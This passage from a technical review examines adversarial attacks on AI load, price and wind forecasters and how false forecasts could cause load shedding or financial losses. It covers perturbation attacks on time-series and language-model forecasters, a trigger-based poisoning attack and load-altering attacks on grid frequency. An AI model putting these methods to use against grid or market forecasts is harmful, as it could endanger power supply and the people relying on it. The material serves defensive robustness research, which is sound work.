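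It is unclear how many grid operators rely on pretrained time-series models. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand, but that outputs that are uneven or that nobody can audit have limited wider use. *Santee Cooper partners with Google in shift toward AI-driven forecasting* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the state-owned US utility plans to use Google's AI tools for weather and load forecasting. Those tools may not include TimesFM. The Dutch grid company Alliander takes the conventional approach of training a separate forecaster for each grid asset (Reeze and Schilders, 2026). The attacks below are best read as tests of a technology that utilities are considering.

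### The 2025 robustness study

*Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* tests six models on eight datasets: TimesFM, Moirai, Chronos, TimeMoE, UniTS and TabPFN-TS. Each model forecast from 128 past readings. The perturbation budget limits two things at once:

$$\|\delta\|_0 \le rL, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The first expression counts the altered readings, and the second is the largest single change. $L$ is the context length and $r$ is the share of readings the attacker may alter, so $r = 0.25$ allows changes to 32 of the 128. The researchers varied both $r$ and $\epsilon$ from 0.25 to 1 and averaged the results.

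They also multiplied $\epsilon$ by the variance of the input, which is odd because recording the same load in watts instead of kilowatts would multiply the readings by a thousand and the permitted change by a million. The rule makes sense if the readings were already in standard deviations, but then the largest budget lets the attacker move every reading by a full standard deviation, which is a large change.

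An untargeted attack in this study pushes the forecast as far as possible from the one the model would otherwise have made. A targeted attack steers it towards a chosen series

$$y_\tau = a\,\hat{x}_\tau + c(\tau)$$

where $\hat{x}_\tau$ is the original forecast for step $\tau$. Setting $a = 2$ with $c = 0$ doubles the forecast, and $a = -1$ flips it, turning peaks into troughs. Setting $a = 1$ and letting $c$ grow steadily makes the forecast drift away from the original.

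To compare models, the researchers used relative error deviation:

$$\text{RED} = \frac{E_{\text{after}} - E_{\text{before}}}{E_{\text{before}}}$$

If a forecast is off by 4 MW on average before the attack and 6 MW after it, RED is 0.5. For targeted attacks, $E$ is the distance from the attacker's target and the sign reverses. If the forecast is 100 MW, the target is 200 MW and the attack moves the forecast to 160 MW, the gap shrinks from 100 MW to 40 MW, so RED is 0.6.

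The measure penalises accurate models. A model whose error rises from 1% to 3% scores 2, while one whose error rises from 10% to 15% scores only 0.5, even though the first is still far more accurate. The researchers acknowledge this and also plot absolute errors.

The table gives RED under untargeted attacks on the three energy datasets: electricity consumption by 370 customers, readings from an electricity transformer, and solar output. The white-box attack is projected gradient descent. The query-only attack tries one small pattern of changes at a time and keeps those that strengthen the attack.

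| Model | Electricity, white-box | Electricity, query-only | Transformer, white-box | Transformer, query-only | Solar, white-box | Solar, query-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 27.25 | 1.45 | 32.45 | 1.66 | 48.79 | 3.03 |
| Moirai | 0.31 | 0.06 | 1.63 | 0.63 | 1.05 | 0.72 |
| TimeMoE | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 1.43 |
| UniTS | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Chronos | – | 0.05 | – | 0.50 | – | 0.63 |
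| TabPFN-TS | – | 0.53 | – | 1.36 | – | 1.64 |

TimesFM's forecasts under attack are too inaccurate for anyone to use. Its average error on the electricity data was 27% of consumption before the attack, so a RED of 27 implies an error of more than seven times consumption, which a crude plausibility check would catch. RED does not measure how much damage an attacker can do while the forecast still looks reasonable, which would be more useful to know. For Moirai on the same data, the white-box result implies an error of about 35% of consumption, up from 27%.

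Chronos and TabPFN-TS have no white-box results because both round their inputs into bins, which blocks ordinary gradient attacks. Their low scores come from the weaker attack alone, so they can't be compared with the other models' white-box results.

The white-box attack steered the forecasts of some models toward a chosen target. Averaged over datasets and budgets, it closed 58% of the gap to a flipped forecast for TimesFM and 47% for Moirai. When the target was a steady drift, it closed 78–80% of the gap for TimesFM and 60–64% for Moirai. It failed on UniTS when the target was half the original forecast, where a RED of −0.76 means the forecast moved away from the target. An attacker can always score zero by leaving the input unchanged, so a negative score means the search went wrong, and a better search might do more harm.

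### Recent readings, sparsity and multi-task training

The researchers computed the gradient for each input reading and marked the 25 with the largest values. These clustered near the end of the context, just before the forecast period. This is plausible because the latest readings best indicate the current level of demand. But the context of 128 hourly readings covered only five days and eight hours, so it left out the same hour a week earlier, which is often the best guide to load. With a longer context, some of the sensitivity might well shift to that reading.

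Longer histories may make forecasts more vulnerable to attack. When the researchers extended the context from 128 to 512 readings, the error under attack grew more than sevenfold. But they kept the altered share at half, so the number of altered readings rose from 64 to 256, and part of the growth in error must come from that increase.

They also suggest that two design choices help. The first is structural sparsity. TimeMoE is a mixture of experts, which sends each input through only a few parts of the network. The white-box attack did little damage to it, but the query-only attack did more on all eight datasets. An attacker with full access to a model can do anything a query-only attacker can, so the white-box attack must have missed more damaging perturbations. The most likely explanation is that the routing disrupts the gradients, as the researchers suspect. Under the query-only attack,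 TimeMoE was the third worst of the six models on every energy dataset, so sparsity seems to have hidden the weakness without removing it.

The evidence for multi-task pretraining, in which a model learns several kinds of task at once, is somewhat better. UniTS was trained this way, and it was robust to both attacks on the energy data. But it is only one model, and it differs from the others in many other ways. Showing that the training made it robust would require training the same network with and without the extra tasks.

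### Language models as forecasters

Some forecasters adapt language models. LLMTime writes the readings out as digits and prompts a model such as GPT-4 to continue the sequence, while Time-LLM converts them into a form suited to a language model trained on text. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) attacked both kinds, along with TimeGPT, without using the models' parameters. Their method estimates the gradient through queries, then moves each reading by a fixed amount, limited to 2% of the dataset's average value, in the direction that pushes the output towards random noise.

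Unlike the 2025 study, they compared the attack with random noise of the same size. These are mean absolute errors on hourly readings from an electricity transformer:

| Forecaster | Unaltered inputs | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMTime with GPT-3.5 | 0.213 | 0.219 | 0.249 |
| LLMTime with GPT-4 | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.232 |
| LLMTime with LLaMa 2 | 0.244 | 0.237 | 0.251 |
| Time-LLM | 0.202 | 0.231 | 0.248 |
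| TimeGPT | 0.192 | 0.193 | 0.198 |
| iTransformer | 0.218 | 0.216 | 0.226 |
| TimesNet | 0.202 | 0.202 | 0.213 |

The attack beat noise every time, often by a modest margin. It raised GPT-4's error by 15%, against 5% for noise. Noise made LLaMa 2 slightly more accurate, so differences of two or three percent may be chance. The paper concludes that language-model forecasters are less resilient than others, which fits GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Time-LLM here. It doesn't fit TimeGPT, whose error rose by 3%, less than that of the two conventionally trained models at the bottom of the table. (TimeGPT is a language model only in a loose sense, since Nixtla trained it on time series.)

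Ma and colleagues applied the same attack to real grid load, in a paper mainly about a detector. On data from PJM's Northern Illinois zone, TimeGPT's mean absolute error rose from 0.282 to 0.448 and TimesFM 2.0's rose from 0.257 to 0.425. On national consumption in Romania, TimeGPT's error nearly tripled, from 0.154 to 0.423. On a second transformer dataset that both groups used, the attack raised TimeGPT's error by 5% in Liu and colleagues' paper and by 28% in this one. Ma and colleagues set the perturbation scale at 0.2, ten times that of Liu and colleagues if the two scales mean the same thing, and this probably explains much of the difference. They also made sure that their attacks worked before testing the detector, so their figures may overstate the attack's effect.

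In their white-box test on the Illinois data, projected gradient descent raised the error of TimesFM 2.0 to 2.6 times its original value. That is serious, but far less than the 28-fold rise the 2025 study found for the older version on customer data under different perturbation budgets.

### The 2026 versions

Nobody seems to have published an adversarial test of Chronos-2 or Moirai 2.0, the current releases. The closest evidence comes from tests with random noise and simulated sensor faults.

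In a comparison by Kaljevic and colleagues, TimesFM 2.5, Moirai 2.0 and TiRex worked from past load alone, whereas Chronos-2 can also use forecasts of weather and other future conditions. Weather inputs improve accuracy, but they come from the data feed that attackers can most easily reach. Kaljevic and colleagues added random errors to these future inputs, scaling the errors for each input to the typical error of a simple statistical forecast of it. The table shows MAPE for Chronos-2 without fine-tuning and for TimesNet, which they trained on each region's data.

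| Future inputs | Chronos-2, New England | TimesNet, New England | Chronos-2, California | TimesNet, California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.44% | 4.02% | 2.72% | 3.08% |
| Exact | 1.92% | 1.91% | 2.47% | 2.40% |
| Typical errors | 2.80% | 2.19% | 3.25% | 2.50% |
| Five times typical errors | 9.14% | 5.17% | 5.65% | 3.72% |

In California, typical errors were enough to make Chronos-2 perform worse than it would have with no future inputs. The New England figures overstate how well both models perform, because the future inputs there include the grid operator's estimate of the next day's demand. Errors of the same size chosen by an attacker would presumably do more damage.

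Sensor faults produce similar results. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026), the fault that hurt Chronos-2 most on transformer data was a sensor stuck at one value, which resembles steady demand. In *TS-Fault*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 forecasters on simulated faults and found that pretrained models were the most accurate on clean data and the most fragile on faulty data. These faults are harsher than random noise because they are placed in the stretch of readings that most affects the forecast. They are still milder than an attack in one respect, because the false values are not optimized against the model.

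## What a manipulated load forecast does to the power system

A false load forecast does harm only through the decisions operators base on it, above all the day-ahead choice of which power plants will run.

### How operators turn a forecast into running plants

Unit commitment is an optimization problem. For every plant $g$ and every hour $t$ of the next day, the operator's software sets $u_g^t$ to 1 if the plant will run and 0 if it won't, and plans an output $p_g^t$ in megawatts. It searches for the cheapest schedule, counting the cost of starting and stopping plants as well as fuel. The planned outputs have to add up to the forecast demand $\hat{L}_t$ in every hour:

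$$\sum_{g} p_g^t = \hat{L}_t$$

Each plant must also stay between its minimum and maximum output:

$$u_g^t\, p_g^{\min} \le p_g^t \le u_g^t\, p_g^{\max}$$

A plant that is off therefore produces nothing. A ramp limit caps how far a running plant can raise or lower its output from one hour to the next:

$$-R_g^{\text{dn}} \le p_g^{t+1} - p_g^t \le R_g^{\text{up}}$$

Operators schedule more capacity than forecast demand requires, because forecasts are never exact and plants break down. Spinning reserve is the spare capacity of plants that are already running, which can raise their output within minutes. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Tan and Zhang set it at 3% of forecast demand, about twice the usual error of their forecasting models.

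On the day itself, operators carry out economic dispatch. They divide the actual demand $L_t$ at least cost among $G_t$, the set of plants that are running:

$$\sum_{g \in G_t} p_g^t = L_t$$

An attacker who falsifies a forecast changes the predicted load $\hat{L}_t$ but not the actual load $L_t$. The operator uses the false forecast to decide which plants to run, and those plants then have to meet the actual load. If they can't, the operator has to shed load.

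### An example with two plants

Suppose a small grid has two 500 MW plants and a 3% reserve rule, and tomorrow's true peak will be 700 MW. With an accurate forecast, the operator needs 721 MW of running capacity and commits both plants. If an attacker lowers the forecast to 480 MW, the rule requires only 494 MW, so the operator commits one plant. At the peak, that plant produces 500 MW, and 200 MW of demand goes unserved unless the other plant can start in time or a neighbouring grid can help. The reserve does little to help because the operator calculated it from the false forecast.

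The forecast in this example must be 31% too low to cause a shortage, but attacks in the Swiss experiment caused errors of only 9% to 13%. A 12% error would lower the forecast from 700 MW to 616 MW, and the operator would still commit both plants, so the attack would have no effect. But if the true peak were 540 MW, the same error would give a forecast of 475 MW, and the operator would commit one plant and fall 40 MW short. The operator in this grid commits the second plant when the forecast passes about 485 MW, so a 12% error causes a shortage only if the true peak lies between 500 and about 552 MW.

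Raising the forecast costs money instead. One plant can meet a true peak of 450 MW, but if an attacker raises the forecast by 12% to 504 MW, the operator starts the other plant unnecessarily and pays for the start-up. Both plants then run at part load, where thermal plants usually burn more fuel per unit of electricity.

A low forecast can also cause a shortage when there is plenty of capacity. Suppose each plant can raise its output by 100 MW an hour, and demand climbs from 300 to 450 MW between 6 and 7 am. Two running plants could keep up. If the low forecast left only one running, that plant would reach 400 MW by 7 am, 50 MW short of demand, even though it could eventually produce 500 MW.

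### Simulations of the day-ahead schedule

Chen, Tan and Zhang simulated this sequence with Swiss demand data. Their grid had seven generators with a total capacity of 11,900 MW, a quarter more than the highest demand, and no transmission limits. Over ten weeks of test data, the attacker altered the temperature data by up to 4°F to push the forecast as low as possible. The operator scheduled plants from the false forecast and then had to meet the real demand.

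| Outcome over 70 days | Attack through a substitute model | Attack with estimated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Days with load shedding | 19 (27%) | 22 (31%) |
| Days when demand rose faster than the running plants could | 63 (90%) | 60 (86%) |

On one of the days with load shedding, the false forecast led the operator to leave a 1,500 MW generator off. Midday demand then exceeded the forecast by more than 1,000 MW, while a 3% reserve at that level of demand is about 240 MW. On another day, the false forecast flattened the rise in demand at 5 and 6 am, and the scheduled plants couldn't increase their output fast enough to meet the actual rise.

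Most days passed without load shedding, even though average errors of around 10% are much larger than the reserve. This is probably because the plants are so large. With seven generators averaging 1,700 MW each, a schedule usually includes a good deal of spare capacity by accident, as in the 700 MW example, where both plants ran with a 12% error.

The ramp figures are harder to interpret because the paper doesn't report how many days would break a ramp limit with accurate forecasts. Generators might have exceeded a limit on some of those 60 or so days without any attack. The simulation uses Swiss demand and weather, but its generators' characteristics come from a textbook. They don't represent the Swiss power system, which gets more than half of its electricity from hydropower, much of which can change output within minutes.

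To measure costs, the researchers pushed the forecast up instead, using three weeks of data. Small temperature changes added little cost, mainly from extra start-ups. Larger ones sometimes produced an entirely different schedule, and on some days they added about $290,000 to $360,000, four to five times the normal hourly operating cost of about $72,000. A normal day costs about $1.7 million, so the worst days cost about a fifth more than usual.

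Forecast errors also shift money between companies. *Design of Load Forecast Systems Resilient Against Cyber-Attacks* (Barreto and Koutsoukos, 2019) models a utility that buys its forecast demand on the day-ahead market and settles the difference on the real-time market. If day-ahead power costs $50 per megawatt-hour and real-time power $80, a forecast 100 MW too low costs the utility an extra $3,000 an hour. The company selling the power gains, so a dishonest generator might want to bias a forecast even if nobody loses supply. If real-time power is cheaper than day-ahead power, a low forecast saves the utility money instead.

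In a follow-up, Chen and colleagues added transmission lines with limited capacity, so distant plants couldn't always make up for a local shortage. They used two standard test systems with 14 and 118 buses (points where lines, plants or customers connect). Capacity was more than 1.5 times the yearly peak, and accurate forecasts never led to load shedding.

In the 14-bus system, an attacker who knew the network and could alter temperatures by 5°F caused load shedding on more than 100 of 122 test days. Falsifying the forecast for a single bus caused load shedding on more than 40 days. Attackers who knew nothing about the network and picked buses at random also caused load shedding, but they needed to falsify more forecasts. For the 118-bus system, the paper gives only a one-day example, in which false forecasts at five or ten buses led the operator to turn off several generators, and some lines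 overloaded.

These rates suggest that the simulated 14-bus grid had very little margin for forecast error. Local forecasts are often wrong without any attack, and an operator who shed load on a third of days because of one bad local forecast would soon change the schedule or the reserve rule.

When demand is flexible, the operator can reduce it instead of shedding load. *Mind the Intention* (2026) simulates a poisoning attack on a 33-bus local network. The poisoned model forecasts normally until a chosen pattern, called a trigger, appears in its inputs. The trigger then makes it overestimate solar output, which affects the schedule in much the same way as underestimating demand. In the simulation, batteries didn't charge enough beforehand, the network bought power at peak prices, and the operator cut back fast charging of electric cars in the evening. Because the operator could restrict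 car charging at any time, the attack caused higher costs and unhappy drivers rather than load shedding.

### Restoring power after a blackout

Operators have much less slack after a blackout. One way to restore a local network is to split it into microgrids, small sections that run on their own batteries and solar panels, and reconnect customers in stages. This plan relies on load forecasts, but demand is unusual when power returns because heaters and refrigerators that normally run at different times all switch on together, an effect called cold load pickup. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, by Chao, Ma and Zhang, assumes that homes reconnected in the morning at first draw 2.3 times their normal demand.

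The researchers simulated this process on a modified standard test feeder, a local line network that delivers power to customers, with 123 buses divided into four microgrids. Most generators in each microgrid produce a fixed, planned amount. One, the grid-forming unit, absorbs any difference between planned and actual demand. From the second stage onwards, the model tightly limits how much that unit's output can change between stages, to keep the microgrid's frequency stable.

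The attack altered a few weather values in the forecasts for seven buses. It left the order of reconnection unchanged, but some stages of the plan were infeasible under real demand. The table shows the fewest altered values that caused a failure. The last column comes from a run with eight altered values.

| Microgrid | Altered values needed | Stage that failed | Demand not restored | Actual demand above forecast at that stage |
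|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No failure | – | 0% | – |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 21.6% | 9 kW of 3,013 kW |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 1.2% | 6 kW of 1,475 kW |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 81.0% | 22 kW of 2,844 kW |

Each forecast used 288 weather values (72 hours of four variables), so altering four of them changed about 1.4% of the weather data. A conventional attack that altered 72 values did about as much harm as the four-value attack to microgrids 2 and 4 and none to microgrid 3, so the choice of values mattered more than the number altered.

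The last column makes it unclear how much of this is due to the attack. The errors that stopped restoration were between 0.3% and 0.8% of demand, smaller than a good load forecaster's errors on an ordinary day. The study assumes that the forecaster is accurate when nobody attacks it, but in practice ordinary errors would often make a plan this fragile fail without an attack.

The ramp limit caused most of the damage. Microgrid 4 absorbed a 21 kW error in its first stage, when no ramp limit applied, but failed on a 22 kW error in the second, even though its grid-forming unit was running at less than half its capacity. A real crew might wait a few minutes or leave a few homes for later. Chao, Ma and Zhang recommend having the fixed-output generators supply more of the load in the early stages, so that the grid-forming unit has more room to respond, and planning with explicit margins for forecast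 error.

### Forecast errors in a real storm

There is no publicly documented case of anyone harming a grid by falsifying the inputs to a load forecast. But forecasts that no one tampered with have been wrong by as much as the attacked ones in the Swiss simulation. In December 2022, Winter Storm Elliott brought extreme cold to much of the eastern United States over a holiday weekend. Forecasts for the 23rd and 24th were off by just under 10% on average, and most were too low, according to MRO's *Winter Storm Elliott Report Highlights Reliability Impact*, a regional reliability organisation's summary of the federal inquiry. The summary attributes the errors to inaccurate weather forecasts, changes in how people used electricity and a lack of past data on extreme cold during a holiday.

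PJM's experience shows how much difference reserves make. *Winter Storm Elliott* (Bryson, Bielak and colleagues, 2023) reports that PJM forecast a load of 126,968 MW for 23 December and called in more than 155,750 MW of capacity, 23% more than the forecast. Demand exceeded the forecast by about 13,000 MW, or more than 10%. Plant failures were a bigger problem, reaching about 34,500 MW that evening and 46,000 MW the next day. PJM cut exports to its neighbours and called on customers who had agreed to reduce consumption on request, using about 4,000 MW of this capacity on the first day and 7,000 MW on the next. Wholesale energy prices reached $3,700 per megawatt-hour. PJM nevertheless avoided blackouts, according to E&E News' *Why the U.S. needs a grid that's 'bigger than the weather'*.

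Other operators shed about 5,000 MW of load in total at different times, according to Power Magazine, with the Tennessee Valley Authority hit hardest. Duke Energy cut off about 95,000 customers in South Carolina alone. The South Carolina Office of Regulatory Staff's *Inspection and Examination Report* (2023) lists the load forecast as one of several causes. More than 5,000 MW of Duke's capacity was out of service at the peak, suppliers cut back power that Duke had bought the day before, and the software for rotating the outages failed, which left some customers without power for over ten hours. A Duke vice president told regulators that a better forecast would not have prevented the blackouts, according to WRAL's *Was Duke Energy's forecasting accurate?*. Duke had an interest in saying so, but the other failures make the claim plausible.

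A forecast error of 10% did not by itself force PJM, a large operator, to cut customers off. PJM had scheduled a wide margin because it knew a storm was coming. It would presumably schedule less on a mild day, which would make the same error harder to cover, but most plants would be working and neighbouring grids would have power to sell.

### Safeguards the simulations leave out

The simulations fix the schedule a day ahead and never revise it, but real operators keep forecasting. At 5:45 am on 23 December 2022, PJM's forecast for 8 am the next day was 8.6% too low, and PJM evaluated it again four hours later, according to a presentation by Sotkiewicz. Operators can then start more plants. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, used its process for this, called reliability unit commitment, during the same storm (*December 2022 Cold Weather Operations Public Report*, 2023). Gas turbines that start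 in under an hour can make up for many forecasting errors, though at a higher cost.

Forecast updates help less with plants that start slowly. Duke had two coal units with a combined 426 MW in a reserve status that required five days' notice, plus about a day to start. An error in the forecast for the coming week can rule out such plants before any update arrives. An attacker with lasting access to a weather feed could also falsify each update. But as the forecast hour approaches, operators can compare the forecast with measured demand, which a false temperature doesn't change.

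Dispatchers can also notice an implausible forecast. According to WRAL, Duke estimates that each degree of cooling in winter adds 200 to 300 MW to its demand. Four degrees would add 800 to 1,200 MW, or 2% to 3% of its estimated peak of 36,543 MW. The attacked Swiss forecasts moved by several times that percentage under the same 4°F limit, because the attacker chose a pattern of changes that the model exaggerated. An experienced dispatcher who saw forecast demand fall by 10% when the weather had barely changed would have good reason to distrust it. A dispatcher would be much less likely to question a 3% error, but ordinary reserves can usually cover an error that small.

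Averaging the forecasts of several weather vendors, as PJM does, offers little protection against an error they all share. During Elliott, ERCOT's vendors changed their forecasts significantly between runs, and the forecasts for the front's timing and intensity were still wrong when it arrived.

Interconnection has a similar weakness. If only one operator's forecast is false, its neighbours can probably sell it power, but in a storm they are short too. PJM's exports peaked at 9 am on 23 December, and PJM then began cutting them as its own plants failed. A false forecast would be most dangerous in weather like this, when the operator has already used up its other options.

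Average error can hide days like these. PJM's mean hourly error for December 2022, the month of Winter Storm Elliott, was only 2.08%, according to Hong Chen's *System Operations Report* (2023). One expert told S&P Global that grid operators' use of average error was "wholly inappropriate".

### Attacks that change demand itself

Attackers could also change demand instead of the forecast. In a load-altering attack, someone who controls many connected appliances, car chargers or batteries switches them on or off together. *From Balance to Breach* (2025) stresses that such an attack requires control of the devices, whereas falsifying data requires only a compromised network link. False prices can also change demand where customers' equipment responds to prices.

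A manipulated load forecast harms the power system by disturbing the grid's frequency, which is normally 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America. Frequency falls when demand exceeds generation and rises when there is too much generation. The imbalance from a forecast error develops over hours, as actual demand drifts away from the schedule. A load-altering attack can create an imbalance within seconds, and even an otherwise perfect forecast would miss it because weather and calendar data don't predict it.

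Doing this on a large grid takes a great many devices. *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure* (2026) cites earlier work that found an attacker would need power equal to 2 to 3.5 times the frequency containment reserve to shift continental Europe's frequency by 1 hertz. That reserve, which responds automatically within seconds, is about 3,000 MW, so the attacker would need 6,000 to 10,500 MW. That is the load of three to five million 2 kW electric heaters, or between half a million and a million 11 kW home car chargers.

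An attacker who times changes in demand well may need to control less load. *The Dark Side of Flexibility* (2025) distinguishes attacks that change demand once from those that switch it repeatedly. *Cyber-Physical Co-Simulation of Load Frequency Control under Load-Altering Attacks* (Forystek, Syrmakesis and colleagues, 2025) explains that in a dynamic attack, the devices respond to live measurements of the grid's frequency. *From Balance to Breach* simulated an attacker who waited until the frequency was already outside its normal range, then altered consumption in step with the battery that was trying to correct it. Consumption changes equal to 15% of the battery's maximum power made the frequency swing rapidly between values outside the normal range. The simulated system was small and had only one battery, so it was much easier to upset than a continental grid.

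Researchers disagree about how serious the threat is to large grids. *Exploring the Effects of Load Altering Attacks on Load Frequency Control* (2025) cites both *BlackIoT*, an early warning about hijacked high-wattage devices, and a reply titled *Not everything is dark and gloomy*, which concerns the grid's existing protections. These include automatic controls that adjust generation and, as a last resort, relays that disconnect some customers when frequency drops too far. In *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids*, Maksud and Lakshminarayana (2025) used a 36-zone model of the British grid to look for the attack size that would trigger cascading failures. They found that batteries providing fast frequency response can help, and that their location relative to the attack matters.

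The two kinds of attack could also interact. Barreto and Koutsoukos note that operators may calculate reserves from load forecasts, so a forecast that is too low can leave the grid more exposed to equipment failures and other attacks. If the reserve is set at 3% of forecast load, cutting an 8,000 MW forecast by 10% lowers it only from 240 MW to 216 MW. The 800 MW of demand that the operator didn't plan for matters more, because it uses up the spare capacity before any sudden change in demand begins.

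## Manipulated price, wind and building forecasts

A false load forecast can mislead electricity users as well as grid operators. Factories, battery owners and other flexible customers plan the next day around forecast prices, and price forecasters commonly use the load forecast as an input. For these customers, the direction of an error can matter more than its size.

Suppose a factory needs 20 MWh over two hours. It normally uses 10 MWh in each, but it can use anything from 5 to 15 MWh in either hour as long as the total stays the same. Power will cost €40 per MWh in the first hour and €100 in the second. Running steadily costs €1,400, and shifting as much as possible into the cheap hour costs €1,100. The factory has to commit to a schedule before it knows the prices, so it relies on a forecast:

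| Forecast prices (hour 1 / hour 2) | Error in each hour | Schedule chosen | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| €40 / €100 | €0 | 15 MWh / 5 MWh | €1,100 |
| €90 / €150 | €50 | 15 MWh / 5 MWh | €1,100 |
| €69 / €71 | €29 | 15 MWh / 5 MWh | €1,100 |
| €71 / €69 | €31 | 5 MWh / 15 MWh | €1,700 |

The forecast with the largest error does no harm. The last two forecasts are almost identical, but the last one costs the factory €600 more than the other, and €300 more than running steadily regardless of price.

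The factory picks the schedule $p_t$ that minimises the forecast cost $\sum_t \hat{c}_t p_t$, where $\hat{c}_t$ is the forecast price in hour $t$. If every forecast price rises by $k$, the forecast cost of every schedule rises by $k\sum_t p_t$. The factory's total consumption is fixed, so this amount is the same for all schedules and doesn't change which one is cheapest. The choice therefore depends only on the price differences between hours.

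An attacker who understands this would try to maximise the factory's real bill instead of the forecast error:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_t c_t\, p_t(x+\delta)$$

Here $c_t$ is the true price and $p_t(x+\delta)$ is the schedule the factory chooses when its price forecaster receives the altered inputs. This decision-aware attack is hard to compute with gradients because schedules change in jumps. In the example, raising the first hour's forecast from €40 to €69 leaves the schedule unchanged, but raising it slightly further can change it. Researchers therefore use shortcuts.

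### Attacks on a factory's price forecast

In July 2026, Clemens Kortmann and Eike Cramer published *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (Demand response means changing consumption in response to prices or requests.) They trained a convolutional network to predict all 24 hourly prices on the German day-ahead market from the previous day's prices and the day-ahead forecasts of load, solar power, and onshore and offshore wind. The training data came from 2023 and 2024, with November 2024 kept for testing.

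The attacker knows the price forecaster completely and alters its inputs with the iterated sign method, using ten steps. The study compares an untargeted attack with a mirror attack, which pushes the forecast towards a reversed price profile:

$$\text{target}_t = \mu - 3(\hat{c}_t - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the day's average forecast price. An hour forecast at €20 below average gets a target of €60 above it, so the factory should buy when power is expensive. Kortmann and Cramer also removed obvious giveaways, such as solar power at night. They judged that changes of up to about 0.1 standard deviations per input could pass unnoticed.

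They first simulated a 1 MW plant that could cut its output by half and store three hours of product. They varied how far it could run above its normal output. With 5% of extra capacity, flexible operation in November saved 3.2% of the electricity bill compared with steady running, and with 50% it saved 8.3%. The attacks affected these savings as follows:

- **Untargeted attack.** Plants kept 90–95% of their savings at the 0.1 limit, and more than 70% even when the limit was 0.5.
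- **Mirror attack.** Plants kept about 90% of their savings at the 0.1 limit and roughly none at 0.5.

The untargeted attack produced larger forecast errors, but it mostly shifted the whole day's prices up or down, like the €90/€150 forecast in the example. Flexibility had little effect on the share of savings a plant kept, but it increased the amount at stake. Under mirror attacks with limits above 0.35, the most flexible plants had higher bills than less flexible ones.

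Kortmann and Cramer then modelled four industrial processes that use electricity to drive chemical reactions. The next table is calculated from their cost figures for November 2024 under the mirror attack.

| Process | Monthly saving without attack | Share kept, 0.1 limit | Share kept, 0.5 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper (15 MW) | €81,000 | 96% | 25% |
| Chlorine (2.3 MW) | €9,000 | 93% | 11% |
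| Aluminium (90 MW) | €305,000 | 94% | −32% |
| Hydrogen (100 MW) | €896,000 | 95% | 12% |

At the 0.1 limit, the hydrogen plant lost €40,900 in a month, on a bill of about €7.3 million. At the 0.5 limit, the aluminium plant would have done better to ignore prices.

These results are reassuring, but they depend heavily on the 0.1 limit. A small perturbation can only reverse the order of hours with similar prices, and using the wrong one of two similar hours costs little. Doubling the perturbation reverses roughly twice as many pairs of hours, and each reversal costs about twice as much, so losses should grow roughly fourfold. When the limit rose from 0.05 to 0.1, losses grew 4.0-fold for hydrogen and 4.8-fold for aluminium, but only 2.4-fold for copper. If operators would overlook changes of 0.2, the hydrogen plant might lose nearly a fifth of its savings instead of a twentieth.

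The attack's effect also depends on the season. Kortmann and Cramer retrained the forecaster for each month of 2024 and repeated the mirror attack on the plant with 50% extra capacity. In summer, flexible operation stayed profitable even at the 0.5 limit, while in winter the savings fell to around zero. Solar power makes summer middays so much cheaper than evenings that the attack had difficulty reversing the order.

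The study may overstate the risk because its attacker has full knowledge of the forecaster, which few real attackers would have. However, the mirror profile is only a guess at what would hurt a factory, and Kortmann and Cramer expect that better-designed targets could cause larger losses.

### Batteries and attackers without the model

A bad price forecast can do more harm to a battery owner who trades on prices than to a factory. The factory has to buy power anyway, so a bad forecast raises its bill, but the battery's whole income comes from price differences. If power is €40 per MWh in one hour and €100 in the next, a battery that buys 1 MWh in the first hour and sells it in the second earns €60, ignoring energy losses. If a false forecast swaps the two prices, a partly charged battery sells 1 MWh at €40 and buys it back at €100, losing €60.

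The conference abstract *Adversarial Data in Demand Side Management* (Cramer) reported considerable losses for a battery when attacks altered the inputs of a neural price forecaster. A later paper, *Adversarial Attacks on Demand Side Management of a Grid-Scale Battery Storage* (Cramer, 2024), dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the model. It simulated a 1,200 kWh battery trading on the day-ahead market throughout 2019. The attacker trains a substitute for the whole decision process, which turns forecasts of residual load (demand minus wind and solar output) into the battery's purchases and sales. The substitute is a smooth function, so it has useful gradients, whereas the real schedule changes in jumps. The attacker then changes the forecasts in one step to push the trades towards their historical average, because a battery that ignores prices is expected to earn little.

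On one July day, the attacked battery charged between 6 and 7 am, when the price was at its peak. Over the year, profits from two neural price forecasters fell quickly as the attack grew stronger and eventually became losses. Profits from a LASSO regression, a linear model whose training shrinks its weights towards zero, declined much more slowly. This fits the rule that a linear forecaster's exposure to attack depends on the sum of its absolute weights. Without any attack, however, the regression earned significantly less than the neural networks.

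Cramer's attacker needs a record of the company's trades, which a company would normally keep private. But the attacker could be someone in the same market. *Adversarial attacks in demand-side electricity markets* (Melendez and Matamala-Aguayo, 2025) studies malicious participants who make undetectable changes to input data.

### Wind and solar forecasts

For the plant schedule, overestimating wind power, like overestimating solar power, amounts to underestimating demand.

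*Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, by René Heinrich and colleagues at Fraunhofer IEE and the University of Kassel, compares two models that forecast wind power eight hours ahead. One is an LSTM, trained separately for each of ten Australian wind farms, that predicts a farm's output from its recent output and a short series of forecast wind speeds. The other is a convolutional network that predicts wind power for the whole of Germany from weather maps, each a grid of 100 by 85 wind speeds. In both cases the attacker may change each wind speed by up to about 0.5 metres per second. The table gives the root mean squared error as a share of installed capacity.

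| Forecaster | Unaltered inputs | Random noise | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
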